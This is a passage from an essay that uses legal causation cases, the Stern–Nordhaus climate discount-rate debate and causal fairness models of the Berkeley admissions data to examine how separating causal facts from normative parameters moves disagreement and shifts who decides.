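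The pen experiment complicates this claim. If ordinary speakers treat the professor as more of a cause because he broke a rule, then the ordinary distinction already depends on norms. A psychologist can establish where people draw that distinction, but a defendant may still ask why a court should draw it there.

*Causation in the law* (Wright 2001) describes several groups of critics of Hart and Honoré, the "causal minimalists", who think that social policy does or should determine the extent of liability. Some of them would drop the concept of causation and appeal to policy directly. Others would redefine it in terms of policy, or keep it as useful rhetoric that can disguise the policy being pursued. A two-layer design is supposed to prevent this last option, which lets a judge present a normative decision as a discovery about causes. The dispute has not ended, and the current Stanford Encyclopedia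 of Philosophy entry still tries to extract a concept of legal cause from sixteen legal facts about liability in Anglo-American law.

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928) shows how a disagreement can continue after the facts are settled. Railway guards helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel of fireworks out of his arms. The fireworks exploded, and some scales at the other end of the platform fell on Helen Palsgraf. All the judges could accept that she would not have been hurt if the guards had left the man alone. Judge Andrews, who dissented, treated the case as a question of proximate cause and said that deciding where to stop tracing consequences was "practical politics". Judge Cardozo, for the majority, held that the railway owed her no duty of care in the first place, because nobody could have foreseen that the parcel endangered her.

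Cardozo's approach also changed who decided. In American courts, the jury usually decides proximate cause and the judge usually decides duty. The jury had found for Palsgraf, but she lost on appeal because the majority treated the limit on liability as a matter of duty. A designer could similarly change who decides by reclassifying a disputed parameter. If the designer makes "the agent need not water the neighbour's flowers" a fixed limit on the software's functions, the household may no longer be able to change it.

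Norms also affect the factual stage. In *Summers v. Tice* (Supreme Court of California, 1948), two hunters negligently fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not prove whose gun it came from. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, and each hunter was only 50 per cent likely to have done so. Under that rule the injured man would have recovered nothing, although one of the two had certainly shot him. The court instead required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and held both liable when neither could.

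The hunters' case is difficult for Betz's strategy because a court must award damages or refuse them, while an expert witness can give a hedged answer, such as "there is an even chance that it was the first hunter". The court in that case dealt with the uncertainty by deciding who should bear the risk of a mistake. On the whole, the two-stage inquiry seems to have narrowed disputes when the but-for test gives a clear answer. In harder cases the disagreement has moved to legal cause and duty or to the burden of proof, and sometimes from a jury to a judge.

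### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

Climate economists have to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with damage that may occur a century later. They do this with a discount rate, which says how quickly the value of a future benefit falls as it becomes more distant. A common formula, the simple Ramsey Rule, divides the rate into parts:

r = δ + η × g.

Here δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If future people are twice as rich, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

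Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government in 2006, and the American economist William Nordhaus stated their parameters openly. These are the approximate values that economists usually quote, with the present value of $1 million of damage in 100 years:

| Economist | δ | η | g | Discount rate r | Value today of $1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249,000 |
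| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4,700 |

The same damage counts for about 53 times as much under Stern's rate, so he recommended much stronger action than Nordhaus did. We can use the formula to trace the gap between their rates by changing Stern's values to Nordhaus's one at a time. Raising δ to 1.5 per cent brings the rate to 2.8 per cent. Raising η to 2 then brings it to 4.1 per cent, and raising the growth rate to 2 per cent brings it to 5.5 per cent. In this order, each change accounts for about a third of the gap. The growth rate is a forecast, so evidence can in principle settle that part.

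Publishing the values of δ and η made it clear which numbers mattered, but economists then argued about whether to justify them by ethics or by observation. Stern treated them largely as ethical choices. He saw no good reason to care less about people because they are born later, and kept δ slightly above zero only to allow for the chance that humanity will not survive. Nordhaus thought the parameters should fit the rates of return that people actually get from saving and investing. In the two-layer design, Stern's view puts the parameters in the normality layer, while Nordhaus's puts them much closer to the causal layer.

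*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether experts came any closer to agreement. The researchers asked specialists for their views on the discount rate and, separately, on its components. In an earlier version of the study, over 200 experts recommended rates from 0 to 10 per cent, with an average of 2.27 per cent. Most did not follow the simple Ramsey Rule when recommending a rate, yet more than three-quarters found the median recommendation of 2 per cent acceptable. At that rate, the $1 million of damage is worth about $138,000 today.

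The experts agreed more about the total discount rate than about how to reach it. This counts slightly against the view that people make progress by stating every parameter separately, because a committee that had to agree on δ before discussing η might never have reached 2 per cent. But finding a rate acceptable is a weaker commitment than recommending it. The survey also concerned the rate for risk-free benefits, whereas the market returns that Nordhaus wanted to match include some reward for risk, so 2 per cent does not simply fall between his position and Stern's.

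The survey also cannot show that economists are the right people to choose the rate. They know more than most people about growth and interest rates, but their view of what we owe future generations does not obviously deserve extra weight. Most of the people with the most at stake have not been born, so they cannot challenge the rate.

Governments can set the discount rate for their own decisions, and they can change it. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget adopted a default rate of 2 per cent for federal cost-benefit analysis. In January 2025 President Trump ordered it to return to its 2003 guidance, which used rates of 3 and 7 per cent. At 7 per cent, $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $1,150 today. Disagreement shrank somewhat among experts and moved from the conclusions to the parameters and their justification, while whoever was in power chose the official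 rate. Because the rates were public, critics could at least calculate the effect of the reversal on the day the order came out.

### Acceptable paths in causal fairness

Causal fairness measures most resemble the AI measures discussed so far, because their designers declare norms about parts of a causal model. The designers draw the paths by which a protected characteristic, such as sex, could affect a decision. They then declare which paths are acceptable and count only the effect along the others as unfair.

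The standard example comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973 it admitted about 44 per cent of the men who applied for graduate study and 35 per cent of the women. The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues found that most departments did not favour men. Women had tended to apply to departments that turned down more applicants of both sexes. An invented university with two departments shows how this happens. Department A admits 60 per cent of its applicants and department B admits 20 per cent, whatever their sex:

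| Applicants | Apply to A | Apply to B | Admitted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50% |
| Women | 25% | 75% | 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30% |

The whole gap of 20 percentage points runs through the choice of department. The unfair gap is 0 if the designer declares that path acceptable and 20 points if not. Both results come from the same data and equations, so a critic can see that they differ only because of the declaration.

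A defender of the university might say that applicants are free to choose their subject. A critic might answer that schools had steered girls away from certain subjects, or that the university gave more places to the departments that men preferred. Each could ask to add a variable that splits the path into an acceptable part and an unacceptable one. The disagreement could then continue within the causal model, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection would extend it, since they doubt that "sex" and the expectations that shape women's choices are separate variables.

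Designers can also reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they add the paths together. In the earlier loan example, the direct effect of the applicant's gender and its effect through the intermediate check cancelled out. A bank that declares only the overall effect relevant would judge this applicant's case fair, while an auditor who counts the direct path as unfair would not. I think most people would side with the auditor if they knew that the check had merely hidden the direct effect.

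The data may not settle the factual part either. To measure the path through the choice of department, an analyst has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both where people apply and whether they get in. If stronger candidates tend to apply to department A, an analyst comparing applicants within departments could mistake their qualifications for the effect of the department, or miss a real bias. The auditor who uses a "sensitivity budget" to limit the unknown share of harmed patients makes the same kind of assumption, which also needs defending.

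Some recent work tries to inform the normative choice instead of making it. In 2025 Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim published a method for calculating how much closing each path reduces predictive accuracy and how much it narrows the gap between groups. Suppose closing one path removes 8 points of a gap and makes a bank's predictions 1 per cent worse, while closing another removes 2 points for the same loss of accuracy. Someone who cares about both fairness and accuracy has good reason to start with the first path. But the figures do not determine how much accuracy to give up, and a path that is unacceptable in principle would remain so even if closing it greatly reduced accuracy.

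Designers can base some normality parameters on law. In the United States, an employer can defend a hiring practice that disadvantages one group by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A strength test for firefighters may pass even though it excludes more women than men. A designer who declares the causal path through strength acceptable can cite this rule, which gives the parameter some authority, but someone still has to judge how much strength the job requires.

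The law itself is in dispute. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate. The order did not repeal the employment statute, and workers could still sue. A fairness measure based on enforcement would have become more permissive after the order, but one based on the statute would not.

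Causal fairness has probably reduced one kind of disagreement, since people who look at the university's figures no longer need to argue about whether the departments treated men and women differently. Much of the remaining dispute is now about which paths are acceptable, and the people who decide this have partly changed. When an admissions committee weighed these questions case by case, a rejected applicant could write to the committee. If a software company declares the acceptable paths for hundreds of universities, she can read the declaration, provided the company publishes it, but she may have nobody to appeal to unless her university keeps the power to change it.
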